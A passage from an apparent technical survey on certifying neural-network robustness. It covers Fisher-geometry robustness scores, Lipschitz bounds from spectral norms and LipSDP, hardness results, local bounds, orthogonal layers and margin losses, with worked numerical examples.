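For a softmax classifier, $\nabla\log p_k$ is the gradient of score $k$ minus the average gradient, weighted by the probabilities. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) derives this form and uses it in training. In matrix notation,

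$$G=J^T\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^T\big)J.$$

With two classes, this reduces to $p(1-p)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^T$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. The top eigenvalue of this matrix is $p(1-p)\|\nabla f\|^2$.

This eigenvalue depends on the network's confidence, which is not a reliable measure of the distance to the boundary. In the softplus example, $p=2/3$ and the eigenvalue is 0.44. Doubling all scores raises the eigenvalue to 1.28, and multiplying the original scores by 10 lowers it to 0.19, but the distance to the boundary is 0.460 in all three cases.

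Computing a radius from the eigenvalue also fails. The divergence from the original distribution is 0.0566 at a tie, but the second-order formula reaches that value only at a perturbation length of 0.505, which is beyond the true boundary.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the top eigenvalue of $G$ as a robustness score, intended as a diagnostic to complement attacks. $G$ has rank at most the number of classes, so the eigenvalue can be computed from a small matrix without building $G$. The paper also bounds the eigenvalue by $\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\|J\|^2$, but this bound is missing a factor of 2. For two equally likely classes, $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^T$ has an eigenvalue of $1/2$, while $\max_k p_k(1-p_k)$ is $1/4$.

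They compared the score with two standard attacks, CW and PGD, on four CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Mean top eigenvalue | Mean of its reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The models with the highest and lowest mean eigenvalues also had the highest and lowest CW success rates. The ranking of the models in between depends on whether one averages the eigenvalues or their reciprocals. ViT-B-16 is more robust than ResNet18 by the mean eigenvalue but less robust by the mean reciprocal, and the results of both attacks agree with the mean reciprocal. The eigenvalues matched the attack results less well across datasets. ResNet18 had a mean eigenvalue of 1.11 on ImageNet and 5.95 on medical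 images, yet CW succeeded on 95% of the ImageNet inputs and only 37% of the medical ones.

Estimating the eigenvalue is even harder without access to gradients. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the Rayleigh quotient along random directions and kept the largest value. On the medical images, this gave 0.0056 instead of 5.95, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space almost never aligns with the top eigenvector.

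### When length is the wrong measure of size

For text, a perturbation's Euclidean length matters little compared with whether the rewritten sentence keeps its meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a proxy model to measure this. The attacker may use any paraphrase that the proxy model maps close to the original, and tries to move the target model's internal representation as far as possible.

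They describe paraphrases near a given text by a continuous vector $v$. If $J_T$ and $J_P$ are the Jacobians of the target and proxy models with respect to $v$, the squared movements are approximately $v^TAv$ and $v^TBv$, with $A=J_T^TJ_T$ and $B=J_P^TJ_P$. The attacker's best ratio is the generalized Rayleigh quotient

$$\lambda^*=\max_{v\ne0}\frac{v^TAv}{v^TBv}=\lambda_{\max}\big(B^{-1/2}AB^{-1/2}\big).$$

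With $A=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $B=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, the target and the proxy are both most sensitive along the first axis, and the ratio of their sensitivities there is 1. Along the second axis the ratio is 4, so the best attack is in that direction, where the proxy's output barely changes. If some direction changes the target but not the proxy, $\lambda^*$ is infinite.

For a classifier that ends in a linear layer with a unit weight vector $w$, only movement of the representation along $w$ affects the prediction. If the proxy distance is at most $b$, that movement is at most $b\sqrt{\Sigma}$, where $\Sigma=w^TJ_TB^{-1}J_T^Tw\le\lambda^*$. The prediction can flip exactly when $b\sqrt\Sigma>\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the distance from the text's representation to the classifier's boundary.

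That statement is exact only for the linearized model. The same limitation applies to the condition $b\sqrt{\lambda^*}\le\gamma$, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call a no-flip certificate. Like the top singular value of the Jacobian and the Fisher eigenvalue, $\lambda^*$ describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the input. Using it to certify robustness at a finite radius also requires a bound on the remainder, the part of the change that the approximation leaves out.

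Their Theorem 3.2 states what is missing. If the remainder along $w$ is at most $R(b)$ for every $v$ with $v^TBv\le b^2$, then

$$b\sqrt{\Sigma}+R(b)<\gamma$$

rules out a flip for all those $v$. When the target's second derivatives are bounded, $R(b)$ is of order $b^2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $B$. A direction that the proxy barely registers can therefore hurt twice, by raising $\lambda^*$ and by loosening the remainder bound.

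Curvature methods compute limits on second derivatives. In the softplus example, the gradient alone suggested an invalid radius of 0.490, and adding the curvature limit gave a valid radius of 0.426. For text, there are two further gaps. The condition $v^TBv\le b^2$ only approximates the real proxy distance, and actual paraphrases are separate points that may not lie on the continuous family.

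## Stacks of ordinary layers: multiplying spectral norms and doing better

The curvature bound for deep networks grew so quickly because it contained the square of a product of spectral norms. That product is also the oldest bound on the Lipschitz constant of a deep network. It is sound and takes little computation, but for most trained networks it is far too large to certify anything useful.

### The product bound

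When one function follows another, their Lipschitz constants multiply. If the first stretches a change of length $\|\delta\|$ to at most $L_1\|\delta\|$, the second stretches the result to at most $L_2L_1\|\delta\|$. A linear layer has its spectral norm as its constant. A bias shifts both inputs equally and drops out of the difference. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. For a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$ and ReLU activations, therefore,

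$$L\ \le\ \|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

The same formula holds for any activation with slopes of at most 1, though a smaller maximum slope gives a tighter bound. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so each sigmoid layer divides the product by 4. Luo and colleagues point out that some of the literature lists the sigmoid's constant as 1, which is valid but makes the bound 4 times looser for each sigmoid layer.

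The bound goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which computed it layer by layer for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The five convolutional layers had norms of at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. Each bound is modest, but their product is about 793,000. With that constant, an image with a margin of 10 would get a certified radius of about 0.000009. The paper also suggested penalizing the norms during training, and later work pursued this idea.

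The matrix of a convolutional layer is usually too large to write down. Szegedy and colleagues used a Fourier transform to find its norm. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses automatic differentiation instead. For a layer $g(x)=Wx+b$, the gradient of $\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(0)\|^2$ is $W^TWx$, so repeatedly taking this gradient and rescaling it to length 1 converges to the direction that $W$ stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a number slightly too small to use in a proof.

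### Why the product is too large

For the product to be exact, the direction that one layer stretches most would have to come out as the direction that the next layer stretches most. Consider

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But $W_2$ shrinks exactly what $W_1$ stretches, and $W_2W_1$ is the identity. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, with or without a ReLU between the layers.

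In this example the mismatch comes only from how the individual ReLU units are scaled. Dividing a ReLU unit's input weights by a positive number and multiplying its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. If we use 10 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second, both matrices become the identity and the product bound becomes 1. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, search for the best such rescaling with a standard optimizer. Rescaling can't remove a mismatch between directions that mix many units.

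Scaman and Virmaux estimate how loose misalignment could make the product bound in the extreme case, where each matrix has one dominant singular value and the singular vectors of neighbouring layers are random. The activation can then align these vectors only by switching off the units that contribute with the wrong sign. In wide layers, this leaves an overlap of about $1/\pi$, so each activation layer makes the product bound too large by a factor of about $\pi$. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers between them, which gives a total factor of about 100.

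The activations themselves are the other source of looseness. The product bound assumes only that an activation doesn't stretch differences, but a ReLU also never reverses them, and it often erases them altogether. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and the margin function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

Its slope is 1 for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The input weights $(2,1)$ have norm $\sqrt5$ and the output weights $(1,-1)$ have norm $\sqrt2$, which gives a product bound of about 3.16. The best rescaling lowers this only to 3, the sum of the absolute weights along the two paths. The product bound would be the same if the output weights were $(1,1)$, in which case the Lipschitz constant would be 3.

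Scaman and Virmaux measured the total effect on small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search finds nearly the true Lipschitz constant. They also tested their own method, SeqLip, which splits the network at its activation layers and, for each of these layers, finds the pattern of slopes between 0 and 1 that gives the largest norm.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
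|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The true constant hardly grows with depth, while the product bound goes from 5 to over 1,000 times too large. SeqLip removes some of this excess, but its exact version has to try every on/off pattern of a layer and is feasible only for about 20 units. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check. The search may miss the maximum, so its result is an estimate and not a certificate. On AlexNet, with different weights from those of Szegedy and colleagues, the product bound was 36 million and the greedy estimate was 5.5 million.

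*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same two explanations for an even larger gap. For AlexNet, the paper's analytic bound was 2,510, while the largest sampled ratio was 0.0073. Sampling usually misses the steepest places, so the true constant could be far above 0.0073.

### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of input space, and its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope on any of them. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing this constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Consider $f(x)=\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}(a_k\cdot x)$. In each region, the gradient is the sum of the vectors $a_k$ whose units are on. If the $n$ vectors are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs at some input, so the constant is the length of the longest sum over all $2^n$ subsets. The squared length is a quadratic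 form in the on/off pattern, and maximizing a quadratic form over a box is the same kind of problem that made per-pixel certificates hard for one quadratic layer.

With two hidden layers, even a rough approximation is hard. Kuang and colleagues give an example that suggests why:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)\big).$$

The product bound is a million, but the outer unit never switches on, so the true constant is 0. In general, deciding whether a unit can ever switch on is a verification problem. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that it is NP-hard to decide whether the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is ever positive. If we apply one more ReLU to that output (in a network without biases), the Lipschitz constant is greater than zero if the output is ever positive and zero otherwise. Approximating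 the constant within any factor would therefore settle whether the output is ever positive. So unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee a limit on how loose its bound is for every network with two or more hidden layers.

Having few inputs doesn't help much either. For $n$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, checking every region takes time that grows roughly like $n^d$. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm can substantially improve the exponent, even with one hidden layer. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that the Euclidean constant is hard to compute in the same sense for convex networks with one hidden layer, although such networks are easy to minimize. With enough layers,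 the problem is hard even for a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) stacks $n$ layers that each fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, which divides it into $2^n$ pieces, and then encodes a logic problem in the slopes.

Verifying a single input exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Exact verifiers use logic solvers or integer programming, but their running time grows exponentially with network size in the worst case (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019, *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*).

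### LipSDP: one matrix for the whole network

The product bound treats the layers separately and uses almost no information about the activations. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) improves on both points with a semidefinite program called LipSDP. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

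1. Compare two arbitrary inputs and let $s$ be the difference between them. For hidden unit $i$, let $u_i$ be the resulting change in the unit's input and $d_i$ the change in its output. All biases cancel.
2. Because the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, $d_i$ lies between 0 and $u_i$. This is equivalent to the quadratic inequality $d_i(u_i-d_i)\ge0$.
3. Choose a multiplier $t_i\ge0$ for each unit and add up the inequalities. The sum $\sum_it_id_i(u_i-d_i)$ is non-negative for every pair of inputs.
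4. Look for a number $\rho$ and multipliers such that, for all vectors $s$ and $d$,
$$\rho\|s\|^2-\|\text{output change}\|^2-\sum_it_i\,d_i(u_i-d_i)\ \ge\ 0.$$
For the changes that actually occur in the network, the last sum is non-negative, so the squared output change is at most $\rho\|s\|^2$. Hence $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.
5. Each $u_i$ is a linear function of the changes in the previous layer, so the left-hand side is a quadratic form in $s$ and $d$ together. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The entries of that matrix are linear in $\rho$ and the multipliers, so a semidefinite program finds the smallest $\rho$.

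This is the S-lemma argument used for the single quadratic layer, but with one constraint per hidden unit instead of just one. With multiple constraints, the S-lemma no longer guarantees an exact answer, but any $\rho$ and multipliers that pass the eigenvalue test still give a valid bound.

For the two-unit network above, $u_1=2s$, $u_2=s$, and the output changes by $d_1-d_2$. The multipliers 2 and 4 with $\rho=4$ give

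$$4s^2-(d_1-d_2)^2-2d_1(2s-d_1)-4d_2(s-d_2)=(2s-d_1-d_2)^2+2d_2^2.$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 2, compared with the product bound of 3.16.

The true constant is 1, but no choice of multipliers can prove it. The inequalities allow the first unit to be on while the second is off, which would give a slope of 2. That never happens in this network, because both units switch on at zero, but it does happen in $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, which has the same weights and a slope of 2 between 0 and 10. LipSDP ignores biases, so its bound must hold for both networks. Kuang and colleagues prove that, in ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer of width $d$, changing only the biases can move the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to $d$.

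For the same reason, LipSDP can never return less than the norm of $W_K\cdots W_1$, the slope the network would have with every unit on. Fazlyab and colleagues use this norm as a lower bound on the true constant, and find that the true constants of their MNIST networks are very close to it. However, a network's true constant can be smaller than this norm. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has slope 1, although its weight matrices multiply to 2. A LipSDP result close to the norm therefore means that LipSDP can't return a much smaller bound, not necessarily that the bound is tight.

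Misaligned layers don't prevent a good bound when every unit has its own multiplier. For $W_1$ and $W_2$ above, the multipliers 0.02 and 200 give a Lipschitz bound of 1. Fazlyab and colleagues also offer LipSDP-Layer, a variant that needs less computation because it uses one multiplier per layer. Its bound for the same network is about 50, because no single multiplier works well for both units.

To certify a classifier, one can run LipSDP on each margin function separately, which again avoids the factor of $\sqrt2$.

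### An error in the original multipliers

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which they described as the most accurate. It also uses inequalities for pairs of units, on the grounds that all units apply the same activation. For units $i$ and $j$ the inequality is

$$\big(d_i-d_j\big)\big((u_i-u_j)-(d_i-d_j)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The multipliers then form a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. But this inequality does not always hold, so the resulting bound can be too small.

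The ramp function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ shows the failure. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both units receive the same change in input, $u_1=u_2=s$, so the pair inequality reduces to $-(d_1-d_2)^2\ge0$. This forces the two outputs to change equally and the margin function to be constant. But as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the first unit's output rises by 1 and the second unit's stays at 0. With a pair multiplier of at least 1, the matrix condition holds for every $\rho>0$, so LipSDP-Network would certify an infinite radius for a function that isn't constant.

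The pair inequality holds for the inputs and outputs of two units at a single network input, since they are two points on the same curve. But LipSDP compares two network inputs, and each unit starts from its own point on the curve, so two units can respond differently to the same change, as they do on the ramp.

Dropping the pair inequalities and keeping one multiplier per unit fixes the error by making the matrix of multipliers diagonal. For the ramp, setting both multipliers to 2 gives the correct constant, 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) states the theorem in this form and credits the counterexamples to *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli and colleagues, 2020). The original variants with one multiplier per unit (LipSDP-Neuron) or per layer (LipSDP-Layer) already used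 diagonal matrices, so the error doesn't affect the main comparisons in the 2019 paper. Anyone implementing LipSDP should still check which set of multipliers a source uses, because the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues repeats the original set.

### Run times and faster versions

With a general-purpose solver on a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000 units. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each in about 12 minutes, but they had to split it into five-layer blocks and multiply the blocks' constants, which brings back the misalignment problem at every split.

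Later methods mostly exploit the sparsity of the matrix. Because each unit's input depends only on the layer before it, the nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal and directly beside it. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this pattern to replace the single large eigenvalue condition with several smaller ones, and proves that the bound stays the same. ECLipsE (2024) works through the network one layer at a time, passing on a matrix that summarizes the layers so far. ECLipsE and its faster variants construct multipliers that satisfy the LipSDP condition without searching for the best ones, so their bounds are valid but may be looser. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that ECLipsE's memory use doesn't grow with depth. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which turns the semidefinite program into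 an optimization over eigenvalues and keeps the optimal bound.

Splitting the condition into a separate one for each layer takes decomposition too far. As ul Abdeen and colleagues show, the best value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm, so multiplying the layers' constants gives the product bound again.

A cheaper compromise needs no semidefinite program. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder, a technique known as loop transformation. ReLU, for instance, is $\tfrac12u+\tfrac12|u|$. The linear parts of neighbouring layers combine into one matrix, and only the remainder, whose slope is at most $\tfrac12$ in size, requires a product of norms. With one hidden layer this gives

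$$L\ \le\ \tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

This method gives 2.08 for the two-unit network, nearly as good as LipSDP's 2, but 50.5 for the misaligned matrices. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) places it between the product bound and LipSDP, and also optimizes the size of the linear part.

Kuang and colleagues compared several bounds on a three-layer MNIST network of width 100. The product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, and the researchers expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling the units and then multiplying norms gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. For some networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimizer, the rescaled product nearly matched the semidefinite bounds.

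So for a shallow trained network, the semidefinite bound may increase the certified radius by only about half. The gain can be much larger in deep networks. Kuang and colleagues cite a product bound that was too large by a factor of more than $10^{20}$ in 2019 experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues, which included a 100-layer network with random weights. But even an improvement that large doesn't make a bound useful if the new bound is still far above the true constant.

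Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, tested how many hidden layers different methods could handle in 60 seconds on untrained networks with 64 units per layer. An exact integer program reached 3, LipSDP 9, and their own sampling method 11. They describe LipSDP's bounds as very loose. For one of their networks, trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, LipSDP's bound was 356% above the sampled value. But sampling gives only a lower bound, so its better accuracy doesn't help with certification. Part of the difference may arise because LipSDP covers all inputs, while the other two methods cover a limited region.

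*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still described LipSDP-based methods as much less scalable than the product bound.

### Local bounds

A certificate only needs a bound on the slope near one input. Over a small ball around that input, many ReLU units stay on or stay off, and a unit that can't switch has a known slope, 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The biases help determine which units can switch, so a local bound, unlike the global methods, can use them.

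Suppose a unit in the first hidden layer has input weights $w_i$ and receives the value $z_i$ at $x$. For every perturbation of length at most $R$, its input stays between $z_i-R\|w_i\|$ and $z_i+R\|w_i\|$. If this range is entirely positive, the unit's slope is 1, and if it is entirely negative, the slope is 0. Only units whose range includes zero keep the full slope range from 0 to 1. Carrying the ranges forward gives slope ranges for the later layers too. For a unit with slopes between $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, the inequality in LipSDP becomes

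$$(d_i-\alpha_iu_i)(\beta_iu_i-d_i)\ \ge\ 0,$$

and the rest of the method stays the same. When $\alpha_i=\beta_i$, the inequality fixes $d_i$ completely and the unit behaves like a linear one.

In the two-unit network at $x=3$, the hidden units receive 6 and 3. For $R=2$, the first unit's input stays between 2 and 10 and the second's between 1 and 5, so both units remain on and the slope is 1. The same holds for any $R$ below 3. The margin is 3 and the certified radius can't exceed $R$, so we can bring the radius as close to 3 as we like by choosing $R$ close to 3. The true distance is also 3, since $f$ first reaches zero at $x=0$.

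| Method | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Certified radius at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| Product after rescaling the units | 3 | 1.00 |
| Loop transformation | 2.08 | 1.44 |
| LipSDP | 2 | 1.50 |
| LipSDP with local slope ranges | 1 | 3.00 |

Larger networks gain less, and the gain depends on the size of the region. If $R$ is so small that no unit can switch, the network is linear inside the ball and the local constant is the spectral norm of its Jacobian. As $R$ grows, more units might switch and the advantage shrinks. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) measured this on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on AlexNet, where its bounds for a linear layer followed by ReLU rise with the perturbation size and approach the layer's spectral norm. In deep networks, the computed ranges also widen from layer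 to layer, so after a few layers most units may appear able to switch even if they can't.

In the network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the local Lipschitz constant seemed only slightly smaller than the global one, and the computed bound was far above both. For such a network, restricting the region would help mainly by tightening the bound, rather than by lowering the true constant, because it rules out slope patterns that never occur near the input.

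One can also restrict the directions of the perturbation. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) does this for a network that predicts the state of a power grid, where only the sensitivity to certain combinations of inputs matters. If the columns of a matrix $U$ span those directions, replacing the first weight matrix $W$ by $WU$ in the semidefinite program gives the corresponding bound. The paper combines this with narrower slope ranges for a limited set of inputs. For an image classifier, the same change could certify robustness to perturbations confined to one part of the image.

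The drawback of a local constant is that it requires new ranges, and possibly a new semidefinite program, for each input, whereas a global constant is computed once for all inputs.

### What the slope range assumes

Every method here requires a fixed slope range for each unit. Most common activations have one, including those that are not quite monotonic. For example, the slope of GELU, a smooth approximation of ReLU, stays between about $-0.13$ and 1.13. A product bound therefore needs an extra factor of 1.13 per layer, and the quadratic inequality still holds with a negative $\alpha_i$.

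A product of two signals has no such finite range of slopes. If a unit computes $ab$ and only $a$ changes, the output changes by $b$ times as much, and $b$ can be any number. The simplest bilinear unit, $x\cdot x$, has slope $2x$, which grows without limit. No finite $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ cover all inputs, so neither the product bound nor LipSDP applies globally to quadratic layers or gates. Inside a ball around an input, both factors and the slope are bounded, but the range of slopes depends on the input and the radius.

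## Training a network so that its spectral bound is useful

Even a perfect Lipschitz bound would often give a small certified radius for a network with ordinary training, because the decision boundary is close to many inputs. Brau and colleagues compared a standard 56-layer network with one trained under a Lipschitz constraint, using one CIFAR-10 image. The standard network's margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its certified radius cannot exceed that distance. The constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

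The usual solution is to keep the spectral norm of every layer at 1 while training the network to produce large margins. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant is then 1, so the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$, and computing it takes a single run of the network. The value 1 is a convention, because multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged.

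### Holding each layer's norm at 1

Most of these networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy $W^TW=I$. The singular values of such a matrix are all 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. There are three ways to keep weights orthogonal or nearly orthogonal during training.

The simplest is a penalty in the training loss. Cisse and colleagues proposed one in 2017 for what they called Parseval networks:

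$$R(W)=\frac\beta2\,\|W^TW-I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With suitable constants, a gradient step on this penalty alone replaces $W$ by $W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^TW)\big)$, which changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. But the classification loss pulls the weights away again at every update, and there is time for only a few correcting steps, so the norms end up close to 1 and not exactly 1. A certificate has to use the actual norms, and small excesses add up: thirty layers of norm 1.05 have a product of 4.3.

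A parameterization avoids this. The optimizer may choose any matrix $\theta$, and a formula that can only produce orthogonal matrices turns $\theta$ into the layer's weights. One such formula is the Cayley map,

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},\qquad A=\theta-\theta^T.$$

Since $A^T=-A$, the transpose of $W$ is $(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$, and multiplying the two gives the identity. For example,

$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1.5&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

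The map adds computation to training because every step has to evaluate it, including its matrix inverse, and differentiate through it for every layer. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation with the formula $W=I-2V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T$. $W$ reverses every vector in the span of $V$'s columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. $V$ can be narrow, which saves time and memory. A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but in the paper's tests, deep networks built from such layers did as well as networks built from more general ones. The paper's network is called BRONet.

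Making a convolutional layer's small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole layer orthogonal. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a small matrix for each frequency, and BRONet applies its formula to each matrix. With a single channel, each matrix is a single number. In *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026) store these numbers as the layer's weights, so the layer's exact spectral norm is the largest of their absolute values.

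The third way is to build the constraint into the optimizer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with an orthogonal $W$ and multiply it by another orthogonal matrix at every update. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ and $\alpha$ the step size, the basic update is

$$W_{\text{new}}=W\exp(-\alpha S),\qquad S=\tfrac12\,(W^TG-G^TW).$$

The matrix $S$ is skew-symmetric, meaning $S^T=-S$, and the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal. Take $W=I$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a gradient with rows $(2,3)$ and $(1,4)$. Ordinary gradient descent gives a matrix with rows $(0.8,-0.3)$ and $(-0.1,0.6)$, which is not orthogonal. For the same gradient, $S$ has rows $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the exponential update is a rotation by 0.1 radians.

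A matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but the first few terms of its series, $I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\dots$, are enough for the small steps used in training large networks. Hu and colleagues keep between two and four terms after the identity, depending on the size of $A$. The truncation makes $W$ drift slightly from orthogonality, so after each pass through the training data they reset it to the nearest orthogonal matrix. The printed pseudocode omits the step that makes the exponent skew-symmetric, so an implementation needs to take the exponent from the formula instead.

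This update works for square matrices but not for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution shifts the image, and flips its sign if the entry is $-1$. The result requires a kernel that is small compared with the image. On a ring of four pixels, for example, the kernel $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ also preserves length. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one pixel, with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift. It borrows design ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant.

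### Why orthogonal layers waste less

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm would also make the product bound 1, but the earlier pair $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(10,0.1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,10)$ shows why this is not enough. After the division they are $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.01)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,1)$, and together they shrink every input to a hundredth of its length. The bound is still 100 times too large, and the network can no longer produce a large margin. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they stretch every direction equally, so neighbouring layers cannot be misaligned. The product of any number of square orthogonal matrices has a norm of exactly 1.

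The activations can still make the bound loose. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, which shortens the hidden vector, and later layers cannot restore the lost length if none of them may stretch their input. Lipschitz-constrained networks therefore mostly use MaxMin, which takes the hidden values in pairs and puts the larger one first. This only reorders the values, so it preserves length. LipNeXt also preserves length, by taking the absolute value of some entries and leaving the others unchanged.

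In a stack of square orthogonal layers with such activations, the Jacobian is an orthogonal matrix at almost every input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, both globally and around any input, so LipSDP and local bounds cannot improve on the spectral bound for that part of the network. Individual certificates can still be smaller than the true distance. For example, $|x|+1$ has slope $1$ or $-1$ everywhere except at $x=0$, but its value is always positive, so the certificate at any input is finite while the true distance to a sign change is infinite.

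Kuang and colleagues propose an alternative to orthogonal layers. They train ordinary weight matrices with a limit on the product bound itself and replace each hidden value $x$ with the pair $(\cos x,\sin x)$. The derivative of this pair is $(-\sin x,\cos x)$, which always has length 1, so it is never zero. The network also doesn't need biases, which the product bound and LipSDP ignore, because two ordinary weights can replace each bias through the identity $\sin(x+b)=\cos b\,\sin x+\sin b\,\cos x$. For most of the Lipschitz limits they tested, this network reached a lower classification loss than four established parameterizations.

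### Losses that ask for a margin

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have margins close to zero, in which case its certificates are valid but their radii are too small to be useful. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the most common test radius on CIFAR-10 is $36/255\approx0.141$. To certify an image at that radius, the network's margin must exceed $\sqrt2\times0.141\approx0.2$. At a radius of 1, it must exceed 1.41.

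One widely used loss subtracts an offset $m$ from the score of the correct class and divides all scores by a temperature $t$ before computing the usual cross-entropy. With two classes and a margin $M$, which is negative if the image is misclassified, the loss is

$$t\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(m-M)/t}\big).$$

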